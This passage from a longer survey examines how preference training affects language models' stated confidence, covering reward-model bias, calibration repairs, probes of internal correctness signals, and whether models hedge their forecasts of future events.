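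A rise in ECE would not have shown a loss of information either. Suppose a model scores its confidence out of 10, gives equal numbers of answers scores of 7, 8 and 9, and is right on 50%, 70% and 90% of those answers, respectively. Its ECE is 0.10 and its AUROC is 0.71. If training adds one point to every score, ECE doubles to 0.20 but AUROC doesn't change.

If training adds three points, every score reaches the maximum of 10. ECE is then 0.30, and AUROC falls to 0.50 because all the scores are identical.

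This ceiling is one reason stated confidence may lose more information than answer probabilities do. Answer probabilities can all be close to 100% and still differ slightly, as they did in Xie and colleagues' models, but confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 10 can't show such small differences.

AUROC can also fall because training changes which answers are right. If training removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot. That can't explain Llama's result, because its average accuracy was 59% under both kinds of PPO and only the version trained with confidence scores lost AUROC.

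*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model asked to check its work flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. This result is harder to interpret because the share of errors flagged depends on how readily the model flags any answer. If the trained model also raised fewer false alarms about its right answers, it may distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as before. In Leng and colleagues' tests of a DPO version of Mistral, average AUROC hardly changed (0.560 before, 0.558 after).

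### Identical answers with random confidence scores

To find out why confidence rises, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and recorded which version each reward model scored higher.

| Reward model | Better answer preferred, no scores added | High score preferred on the better answer | High score preferred on the worse answer | Worse answer with a high score preferred to better answer with a low one |
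|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

The fourth column is the clearest evidence of bias. Both versions of the worse answer had the same text apart from the score, and ArmoRM preferred the high-scored version in 2,598 cases and the low-scored version in 374. The last column shows that the effect can outweigh quality. Without scores, ArmoRM preferred the worse answer 8% of the time. This rose to 59% when the worse answer had a high score and the better answer a low one.

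The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model that the researchers used as a reward model by comparing its probabilities with those of its starting model. That fits with DPO's small effect on Mistral's stated confidence.

A worse answer in RewardBench isn't always false, so a high confidence score on one isn't always a mistake. The test also doesn't show that human raters favour high confidence scores. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so a reward model has little chance to learn what "Confidence: 9" should mean. It may treat a high number as a sign of a good answer, which would add to its other biases.

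### Two repairs

The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with random scores attached. Let $y_c$ be the answer raters chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and *h* and *l* a high and a low confidence score. If *R* is the reward, the extra training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to pairs that differ only in their scores. It teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After this training, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred the high score on 64% of better answers and 38% of worse ones, down from 97% and 94%. It remained about as good at choosing between answers without scores.

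The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the reply, gets the reward $\hat r$ for the answer alone, and then adjusts it:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, and *w* is a weight that Leng and colleagues set to 2. With that weight, the formula simplifies to

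$$r=\Delta+2s\,(\hat r-\Delta)$$

Stated confidence now works like the size of a bet. At zero confidence, the model gets the average reward however good its answer is. At full confidence, the answer's distance above or below the average is doubled. If the average is 1, an answer worth 2 gets a reward of 3 at full confidence, and an answer worth 0 gets −1.

The bet is a flawed test of honesty because its payoff is linear in *s*. A model maximizes its expected payoff by stating full confidence whenever its expected reward is even slightly above average, and zero confidence otherwise. Like the absolute-gap penalty, the bet is not a proper scoring rule, since it rewards a model for stating high or low confidence in the right cases but not for reporting an accurate number.

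Both repairs lowered ECE for both models, but they restored average AUROC only to about the level of the supervised models. For Llama, PPO-M differs from PPO with confidence scores only in its reward model, and AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.564. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused the drop in AUROC.

The lowest ECE in any of the tests was 0.011, for Mistral with PPO-M on science questions without step-by-step reasoning. AUROC in that test was 0.509, down from 0.588 in the supervised model. The model got 89% of the questions right, so stating about 89% confidence on every question would have produced much the same scores.

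A version of PPO-M for DPO did better. It adds the same comparisons to the DPO loss. Across the 12 tests, it raised Mistral's average AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633, above the supervised model's 0.560. Ordinary DPO on the same extra answers reached 0.575. So preference data can make stated confidence more informative than it was before preference training, provided the pairs teach the model when a high score is appropriate.

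The repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, also didn't make the models much worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality, the supervised Llama scored 7.34, ordinary PPO 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

### What a probe finds inside the model

A model's stated confidence may carry little information about whether its answer is right, even if the model has that information internally. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for it with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. They trained the probe to predict whether an answer would be right, using activations from after the model finished reasoning but before it wrote the answer.

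They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten responses per question. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA's training questions. The next table gives the published Brier decomposition. Each cell shows the value for stated confidence first and the value for the probe second.

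| Model and test | Accuracy | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 73% | 0.184 / 0.081 | 0.052 / 0.001 | 0.059 / 0.116 | 0.194 / 0.197 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.455 / 0.097 | 0.297 / 0.000 | 0.040 / 0.098 | 0.207 / 0.196 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 44% | 0.416 / 0.177 | 0.207 / 0.009 | 0.023 / 0.077 | 0.249 / 0.246 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 7% | 0.532 / 0.076 | 0.480 / 0.019 | 0.001 / 0.004 | 0.067 / 0.061 |
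| Ministral, TriviaQA | 66% | 0.263 / 0.105 | 0.068 / 0.000 | 0.018 / 0.112 | 0.216 / 0.218 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 21% | 0.564 / 0.091 | 0.413 / 0.001 | 0.016 / 0.075 | 0.170 / 0.164 |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 37% | 0.490 / 0.188 | 0.268 / 0.021 | 0.013 / 0.066 | 0.238 / 0.234 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 6% | 0.671 / 0.116 | 0.612 / 0.058 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.059 / 0.059 |

The terms don't add up exactly, because stated confidence varies within the ten bins. The uncertainty differs slightly between the two signals because the models sometimes gave no usable number.

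On the first three question sets, the probe's calibration error is close to zero and its resolution is at least about twice that of the stated confidence. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the stated confidence resolves 8% of the uncertainty and the probe 51%. On SimpleQA, however, neither signal has much resolution, and the probe's Brier score is worse than the score from always reporting the model's accuracy.

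Recalibration closes only part of the gap between stated confidence and the probe. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, compared with 0.015 for the probe, but left AUROC at 0.825. The Brier score improved to 0.128, still well above the probe's 0.081. By ECE alone, the recalibrated confidence would look slightly better than the probe.

### Does the information survive unreported?

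The probe results show that the model's activations contain information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. They don't show that the model formed an estimate and then reported something else. The probe learned from about 10,000 responses marked right or wrong, and it may combine the activations in a way the model never does.

Two findings suggest that the probe picks up more than superficial patterns. It stayed well calibrated on EntityQuestions, where Qwen's accuracy was 27% rather than 73%. Xi and colleagues also trained a classifier on surface features, such as response length, the number of hesitations and the stated confidence. This classifier's average AUROC on the three sets outside TriviaQA was 0.697, compared with 0.814 for the probe.

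However, the probe mostly picks up differences between questions rather than between answers to the same question. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.650. The probe also fails on firm misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every ordering of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67.

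Stated confidence reflects more than the answer's probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), activations from a position next to the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence that summaries of the token probabilities couldn't account for. So a model may draw on internal information about its answer and still give a poor confidence estimate.

These results don't show whether preference training caused the gap, because Xi and colleagues ran the probe only on finished reasoning models, not on versions from before preference training. The gap could have appeared during reinforcement learning on checkable answers or already existed in the base models.

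### Teaching a model to state what it has

Xi and colleagues trained a model to report this information in its stated confidence. They took Qwen's own responses, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. On TriviaQA, the new model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.825 for the original and 0.948 for the probe. The average on the other three datasets rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with the original confidence scores gave 0.814 on TriviaQA, so the gain came from the new labels.

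They also tried self-consistency labels, which give the share of sampled responses that reach the same answer and need no access to activations or marks. The AUROCs were 0.876 on TriviaQA and 0.753 elsewhere, so the gain was about half that from the probe's scores.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried something similar with Google's Gemma 3 4B and reported a failed attempt and a later success. The model originally gave 97.7% of its answers the top confidence level, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on TriviaQA. Probes on its activations reached up to 0.837.

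Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this target is the model's measured accuracy on each question, because setting it requires knowing the right answers.

Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained only on the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, so almost all the training targets were high. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The plan called for stopping at that point.

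Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets shuffled at random gave 0.501, so the model had learned more than a new format. This second experiment was unplanned and needs replication. It also led to the same loss of accuracy.

The trained model wrote either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. It was right on 22% of the questions it marked 5% and 77% of those it marked 95%. This is almost exactly how the overclaimer in the earlier worked example behaved, sorting questions into useful groups but giving them numbers that were too extreme. The numbers were extreme because most of the training targets were, since the model got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the questions. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

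### Confidence before and after solving a problem

In current commercial models, stated confidence can be informative after preference training, at least on some tasks. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve each problem, had them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The study used 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles.

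| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

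Solving the problem helped most in maths, where Claude's AUROC rose from chance to 0.791, a change much larger than the error margins of about 0.09. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE fell by 0.2 but its AUROC barely changed, so solving mainly reduced its overconfidence. Claude's calibration and AUROC on logic both got worse after solving, although the error margins for the two AUROCs overlap.

Kale limited each answer to 450 tokens, which may have cut some maths and logic solutions short. In the second question, Kale also told the model that the answer was its own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in such answers.

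Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed calibration only slightly. Questions about local events in Marathi news were much harder for the models to judge. After answering them, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.579 and Claude 0.616. Among 200 wrong answers that Kale sorted by type, the models were most confident in those with invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% after.

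*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives much higher figures for trivia. On 99 audited TriviaQA questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model. The DeepSeek model got only nine of the 99 wrong, so its figure depends on very few errors.

Grading errors may explain part of the difference from Kale's results. If a model's true AUROC is 0.95 but 40% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, the measured AUROC would be about 0.77, because the model is rightly confident in those answers. Audited questions should have fewer such errors.

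### Could rounding and prompts be to blame?

People round their confidence too, and a model that writes only 90, 95 or 100 might just be copying them. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the confidence reports from six models. Confidence tracked correctness better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual scale of 0 to 100, but the models still preferred round numbers even when the scale had irregular limits.

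Rounding alone removes very little information from a calibrated forecaster's stated confidence. Rounding to the nearest 10% merges beliefs that differ by at most 10 points, which can lower Brier resolution by at most 0.05², or 0.0025. The gap between Qwen's stated confidence and the probe on TriviaQA was 0.057, more than 20 times as large.

Rounding stated confidence loses much more information when a model is overconfident, because its answers at "95%" may include some with a 50% chance of being correct and others with a 99% chance. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that small models gave the top level of confidence to 87–97% of their answers. Their AUROCs, from 0.527 to 0.683, depended on the few answers given lower confidence.

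Changing the prompt does not reliably fix the problem. When models in the same study had to state their confidence as one of ten categories instead of a number, most stopped answering the questions properly. Their accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%, although one model still scored 65%.

Some of the information that rounding hides is still in the probabilities of the digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recovers it by averaging over the digits a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The weighted average of 95 and 85 is 92. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the average would be 94.9. Two answers with the same written confidence can therefore get different scores. In tests with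 Qwen3-32B, these averages contained useful information beyond the answer's token probabilities.

Format and rounding can explain why AUROC is low both before and after training, but not why it changes when format and rounding stay the same. Leng and colleagues used the same prompts and 0-to-10 scale for every version of a model. Llama's average AUROC fell when a biased reward model judged the scores and recovered when the researchers corrected the bias.

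Reinforcement learning without human preferences can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training meant to improve stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but worsened AUROC. The models sampled only a few different confidence values for each question. Adding a supervised stage before this training doubled the number of values, and AUROC was much better.

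Training probably pushes different levels of confidence towards the top of the scale, and rounding then turns them into the same number. Researchers could separate the two effects by averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, for a model just before and just after preference training. If AUROC held steady for these averages but fell for the written numbers, rounding would be hiding information still present in the digit probabilities. If AUROC fell for both, rounding alone would not explain the loss.

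## Do preference-trained models hedge when they forecast events?

When preference-trained models state their confidence in answers to trivia or maths questions, they usually overstate it. But some teams that build forecasting systems from these models report that the models' probabilities for future events stay too close to 50%, and they suspect that preference training is the cause.

Raters can't check a forecast when it is made, so they may judge it by how reasonable it sounds, and 60% can sound more reasonable than 95%.

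### An early hypothesis

The idea that preference-trained models hedge when they forecast appears in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Their system searched for news, asked versions of GPT-4 for forecasts and combined the results. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and compared it with the crowd, the combined forecast of each platform's users. The system's Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149 (lower is better).

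The system did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, probably because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues hypothesised that this came from a "tendency to hedge predictions due to its safety training". They also noticed that the crowd's forecasts improved faster than the system's as questions neared resolution, and suggested that the model kept hedging even as the evidence became decisive.

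The system was well calibrated, with only slight underconfidence near 0% and 100%, and neither binning nor isotonic regression improved its score. These results don't fit simple shading towards 50%, because a forecaster who shades every belief by the same rule is miscalibrated, and recalibration helps. Most of the system's disadvantage against the crowd must therefore have been in resolution. Perhaps it gave the same 10% to events that should have been given 2% and 18%, or perhaps it hadn't found the evidence that made the crowd so sure.

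Halawi and colleagues report further evidence of hedging. On questions where the crowd was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, their system had 7% higher accuracy but a Brier score 0.04 worse. That would fit a system that usually favors the correct outcome but gives it too low a probability. But the paper doesn't make clear which baseline the accuracy was compared with. It can hardly be the crowd's accuracy, because a calibrated crowd is right at least 95% of the time on such questions, which leaves no room for a 7% improvement.

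Several features of the system's design also favored caution. The researchers prompted the model to check whether it was overconfident. The final forecast was a trimmed mean of six forecasts, which gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Three of the six came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned on forecasts that beat the crowd. If the crowd said 3% and the event didn't happen, only a forecast below 3% could beat it, so a model that seldom went that low would have supplied few examples in which near-certainty was justified. To prevent overconfidence, the researchers also dropped any example more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast.

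*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reported a different bias, in which models tended to guess that most events won't happen. This moves forecasts towards 0% rather than 50%. It can also improve a score without any knowledge of the events, because most questions on forecasting platforms resolve "no".

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make the claim most directly in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater. They write that language models have a bias towards 50%, "likely stemming from" RLHF. They say models often forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%.

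The system runs several copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3. Each copy searches the news and makes its own forecast. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. A final step moves the combined forecast away from 50%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, the system's Brier score was 0.1076 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.1110. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

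The report includes two examples of o3 hedging. In the first, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It put the historical frequency at about 61% and arrived at a forecast of 62%, then listed some risks and lowered it to 60%. The index rose, but one outcome can't show that 62% was the better forecast. If 62% was exactly right, moving to 60% worsened the expected Brier score by 0.0004.

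The second question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. o3 wrote that the record had lasted 14 years, which suggested a chance above 99% of surviving any given week. It then wrote that it would "shave the probability from 98% to 97%" to allow for unknowns. This is an explicit hedge, but some caution was reasonable because the month included the Paris Olympics, where the world's fastest swimmers would race that distance.

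In both cases o3 moved its forecast by only one or two points, far less than the drop from 85% to 60% that the report describes. If the model hedges on that scale, it does so before it writes its first number.

### Extremizing

Moving forecasts away from 50% is called extremizing. To combine *n* forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ into one forecast $\hat p$, Alur and colleagues give this formula:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

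The method averages the forecasts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a coefficient *d*. With a single forecast, this is Platt scaling without the added constant. Alur and colleagues set *d* to √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 97% into 99.8%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change, and a forecast on the wrong side of 50% gets worse. *d* would have to be 4.3 to turn 60% into 85%.

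Their final system applies the same multiplication to an already combined forecast. The table shows Brier scores for this and other corrections on the 498 questions. For the last column, they fitted the correction on Halawi and colleagues' questions instead.

| Correction | Coefficient fixed at √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on Halawi and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average forecast | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
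| Extremizing the average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The score was 0.1140 without any correction and 0.1076 with Platt scaling at the fixed coefficient, an improvement of 0.0064, or about 6%. Some of that improvement may come from the supervisor, because 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system. In a separate test, the supervisor alone reached 0.1125, which would leave 0.0049 for the scaling.

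This multiplication keeps the forecasts in the same order, so any improvement came from removing calibration error. If preference training did cause this hedging, a reader can reverse it with one number, and it hid no information about which events were more likely. Alur and colleagues report that changing the prompt was much less effective.

### How much timidity comes from averaging?

Forecasters used extremizing before anyone attributed overly moderate forecasts to preference training. Alur and colleagues take their formula from *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*, a 2014 paper by Baron, Mellers and colleagues about groups of human forecasters. An average can be too moderate even if no individual forecast is, as with the averaged rain forecasts earlier.

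One of the two reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three forecasters give 80%, 95% and 99%. The high and low forecasts are about equally far from 95% on the log-odds scale, but the low one is 15 percentage points off and the high one only 4. This pulls the average down to 91%, while the median stays at 95%.

The other reason is that forecasters know different things. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50%, and two people each find a separate, independent clue that raises it to 80%. Someone with both clues should say 94%, but the average and median of the two forecasts are 80%.

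A benefit from extremizing is not in itself a sign of preference training, because the combined forecasts of human superforecasters also benefit from it. Alur and colleagues found that the best coefficient was 1.72 for the superforecasters' median and 2.27 for their own system. The first coefficient turns an 80% forecast into 92%, and the second turns it into 96%.

Averaging probably explains less of the AI system's underconfidence than of the superforecasters', though. On average, a single forecast's Brier score is worse than that of the group's mean forecast by exactly the variance of the forecasts around that mean. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a randomly chosen forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, so the variance was about 0.0042 and the ten forecasts typically lay about 6.5 percentage points from their mean. If the single forecasts had been calibrated, averaging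 them would have reduced the spread of forecasts across questions only slightly, and a coefficient of about 1.1 would have corrected it, but the best coefficient was about twice that.

So o3's individual forecasts were probably too close to 50% on this benchmark. This is evidence that o3 hedged, but not that RLHF was the reason, because Alur and colleagues didn't test any model from before preference training, and o3 had also undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning.

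The difference between 1.72 and 2.27 also doesn't show that o3 hedged more than a person would. The superforecasters' figure comes from a median of people who may have known different things, while the system's comes from copies of one model. The difference is also hard to measure, because a wide range of coefficients does almost equally well on these 498 questions. Fitting the coefficient improved the system's score by only 0.0005 over the fixed √3.

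In the last column of the table, a correction fitted on Halawi and colleagues' questions achieved only about half of the improvement. This is another reason for caution, because if hedging were a fixed tendency of the model, one correction should work about equally well on any set of questions.

### Confident forecasts without much knowledge

The same system still made confident forecasts when it had less information. Alur and colleagues ran it on live prediction markets in August 2025, with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed during the study, its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and a forecaster who stayed between 40% and 60% could score no worse than 0.36, even by being on the wrong side every time. The system must therefore have made many confident mistakes without search. If the final extremizing step was switched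 on, it would have worsened the score for those mistakes.

GPT-4 made similar mistakes in 2023. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2023) had GPT-4 forecast 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where anyone can post a question, without access to news. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. Correcting these forecasts would mean multiplying their log-odds by a coefficient between about 0.3 and 0.8, which moves them towards 50%.

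Many of GPT-4's forecasts were at or near 50%. Some questions were about strangers' private plans, such as whether someone would reach a New York airport by 2pm, and 50% is a sensible answer to those. Its other forecasts were usually too far from 50%.

The post also splits the Brier score for each of 16 subjects into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports and very badly calibrated on "personal" questions. It did better on politics than on science, with much better calibration but only slightly better resolution, as dynomight explains in the comments. One reader estimated from the plots that the overall Brier score was barely below 0.25. GPT-4 was overconfident on these questions and lacked the information to answer them well.

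*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) entered GPT-4 in a public forecasting tournament. GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, worse than the human forecasters' 0.07 and not significantly different from the score for answering 50% every time. Its forecasts clustered around 60%, and one commenter, gwern, thought it looked as if someone had tuned it to be "mealy-mouthed". But forecasts that accurately reflected a lack of knowledge would cluster the same way, and the comparison covered only 23 questions, too few to tell which explanation is right.

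### Two calibrated forecasters in late 2024

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems compete with one another and with a team of professional forecasters. Its results for the last quarter of 2024 separate calibration from informativeness better than most. Metaculus used its selection methods to pick a single bot, pgodzinai, to represent the AI side, and used the median forecast of ten people to represent the professionals.

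Metaculus found both the professionals and the bot well calibrated. The professionals' forecasts were more extreme, averaging 87% in the highest fifth and 2% in the lowest, compared with 76% and 7% for the bot. The professionals were also better at telling the outcomes apart. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved "yes" than on questions that resolved "no", compared with 26 points for the bot.

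For a calibrated forecaster, that difference equals resolution divided by uncertainty. The professionals therefore resolved about 44% of the uncertainty and the bot about 26%. About a third of the questions resolved "yes", so the uncertainty term was about 0.22. Calibrated forecasters with these differences would have Brier scores of roughly 0.12 and 0.16.

The bot's forecasts were less sharp than the professionals', but that alone doesn't show that it hedged. If about 76% of the events in its top fifth of forecasts happened, raising those forecasts to 87% would have made it overconfident. However, each fifth contained only around 20 questions, so the observed frequency could easily be 10 points off by chance, and the calibration plot can't rule out moderate hedging.

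The bot's worst results don't look like hedging. On the five questions where it lost most to the professionals, it gave 23% or less, the professionals gave 60% or more, and the event happened. It gave 12%, for example, to a question about December temperatures in Miami and Anchorage on which the professionals gave 86%. It was simply on the wrong side. Metaculus thought the professionals were generally better at finding information. On a question about which company would have the largest market value, the bot gave Nvidia 3% because it believed the company was worth $1.2 trillion, when the real figure was $3.6 trillion. (It got lucky, because Nvidia didn't finish first.)

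The bot's developer, Phil Godzin, also designed it to be cautious. In the prompt, he told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes". The bot collected eight forecasts, three from GPT-4o and five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removed the two most extreme and averaged the rest. Any of these choices could pull forecasts towards the middle, even without preference training.

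The AI side had seemed underconfident in the previous quarter, but its forecasts combined those of nine bots from different developers, and this kind of pooling makes forecasts less extreme.

### Near-parity in 2026

AI forecasters have improved much since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

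The Metaculus tournaments, now called FutureEval, collect new forecasts from both language models and professional forecasters. To score a question, they divide the probability the model team gave to the outcome that occurred by the probability the professional team gave it, take the logarithm, and multiply by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
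|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers 99 questions from the spring and gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap between professionals and bots of −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a professional lead that was again well within chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

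Two humans finished ahead of an AI system in the spring Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Luck matters a lot in a contest with about fifty questions, but a forecaster who stayed near 50% would have had little chance of leading it.

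If hedging were the bots' only weakness, their scores on yes-or-no questions would suggest that it shrank from 26 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 10 in spring 2026. This estimate assumes that the professionals correctly give every event an 80% chance and that the bots know just as much but shade their forecasts. Under those assumptions, bot forecasts of 54% would earn an average score of −14.8, matching their actual 2025 score. Forecasts of 70% would earn −2.6, close to their 2026 score of −2.51.

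Bots may hedge more than this and make up for it with better information, or they may not hedge at all and know a little less than the professionals. The professionals' forecast is a median of ten people, so it may be somewhat underconfident too. The spring figure for yes-or-no questions comes from only 63 questions. The near-equal scores rule out a large loss from hedging only if the bots have no large advantage elsewhere. Publishing the best extremizing coefficient for each side, along with the average forecasts for questions that resolved "yes" and "no", would show more about hedging than the overall score does.

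### Finished systems and the models inside them

Developers may correct for a model's hedging, so a forecasting system's good score also doesn't show that the underlying model has stopped hedging. The AIA Forecaster reached its best score with an explicit correction. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on forecasts selected using real outcomes. Torchcast, whose systems led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July 2026, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines commercial models with models it trained itself, but the institute doesn't say what Torchcast's own models were trained on. The institute's account of Cassi's system describes searching, filtering and combining forecasts from several models, and mentions neither recalibration nor training on outcomes.

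Developers disagree about whether models' forecasts need to be pushed away from 50%, which is called extremizing. After the spring tournament, Metaculus asked bot makers for lessons for others. In summarizing their answers, it called extremizing and other kinds of recalibration "contested" and listed avoiding overconfidence as another theme. Metaculus warns that many bot makers lack the means to test such beliefs properly.

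The bots that Metaculus runs itself are the closest thing to uncorrected models. Each bot gives its model the same short prompt and some news, asks for five forecasts and combines them. In spring 2026, the best of them used GPT-5.1 and came 18th out of 173 bots. They aren't a neutral test, though, because Metaculus tells the models in the prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That encourages them to give low probabilities that something will change, whatever they learned from raters.

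None of these studies compares forecasts from a base model with forecasts from its preference-trained version. All 14 models that Halawi and colleagues tested had already been tuned to follow instructions. Their "base model" is the post-trained GPT-4 before their own fine-tuning. A commenter on dynomight's post pointed to OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, but those cover multiple-choice exam questions.

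A base model wouldn't necessarily write better forecasts. Another commenter argued that training on text teaches a model to predict the next word, so when that word is a percentage, the model predicts what a person would write there. If people round to the nearest 10% or avoid extreme numbers, a base model will tend to do the same. Some of the hedging that developers blame on RLHF could come from the human forecasts in the training text.

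To test the claim, researchers would need versions of one model from just before and just after preference training. They would give each version the same questions and news articles, so that search could not affect the result. They would then score individual forecasts rather than averages, and fit an extremizing coefficient to each version. If preference training makes models move their forecasts towards 50%, the coefficient should rise while AUROC stays the same. A fall in AUROC would point to a loss that extremizing could not correct.

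Researchers could also get forecasts from the base model without asking it for a number. They could give it the news up to a certain date, sample many continuations and count how often the event happens in them. If that frequency was informative but the percentages the same model wrote stayed near 50%, the hedging would have existed before preference training.

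## Does preference training make written answers vaguer?

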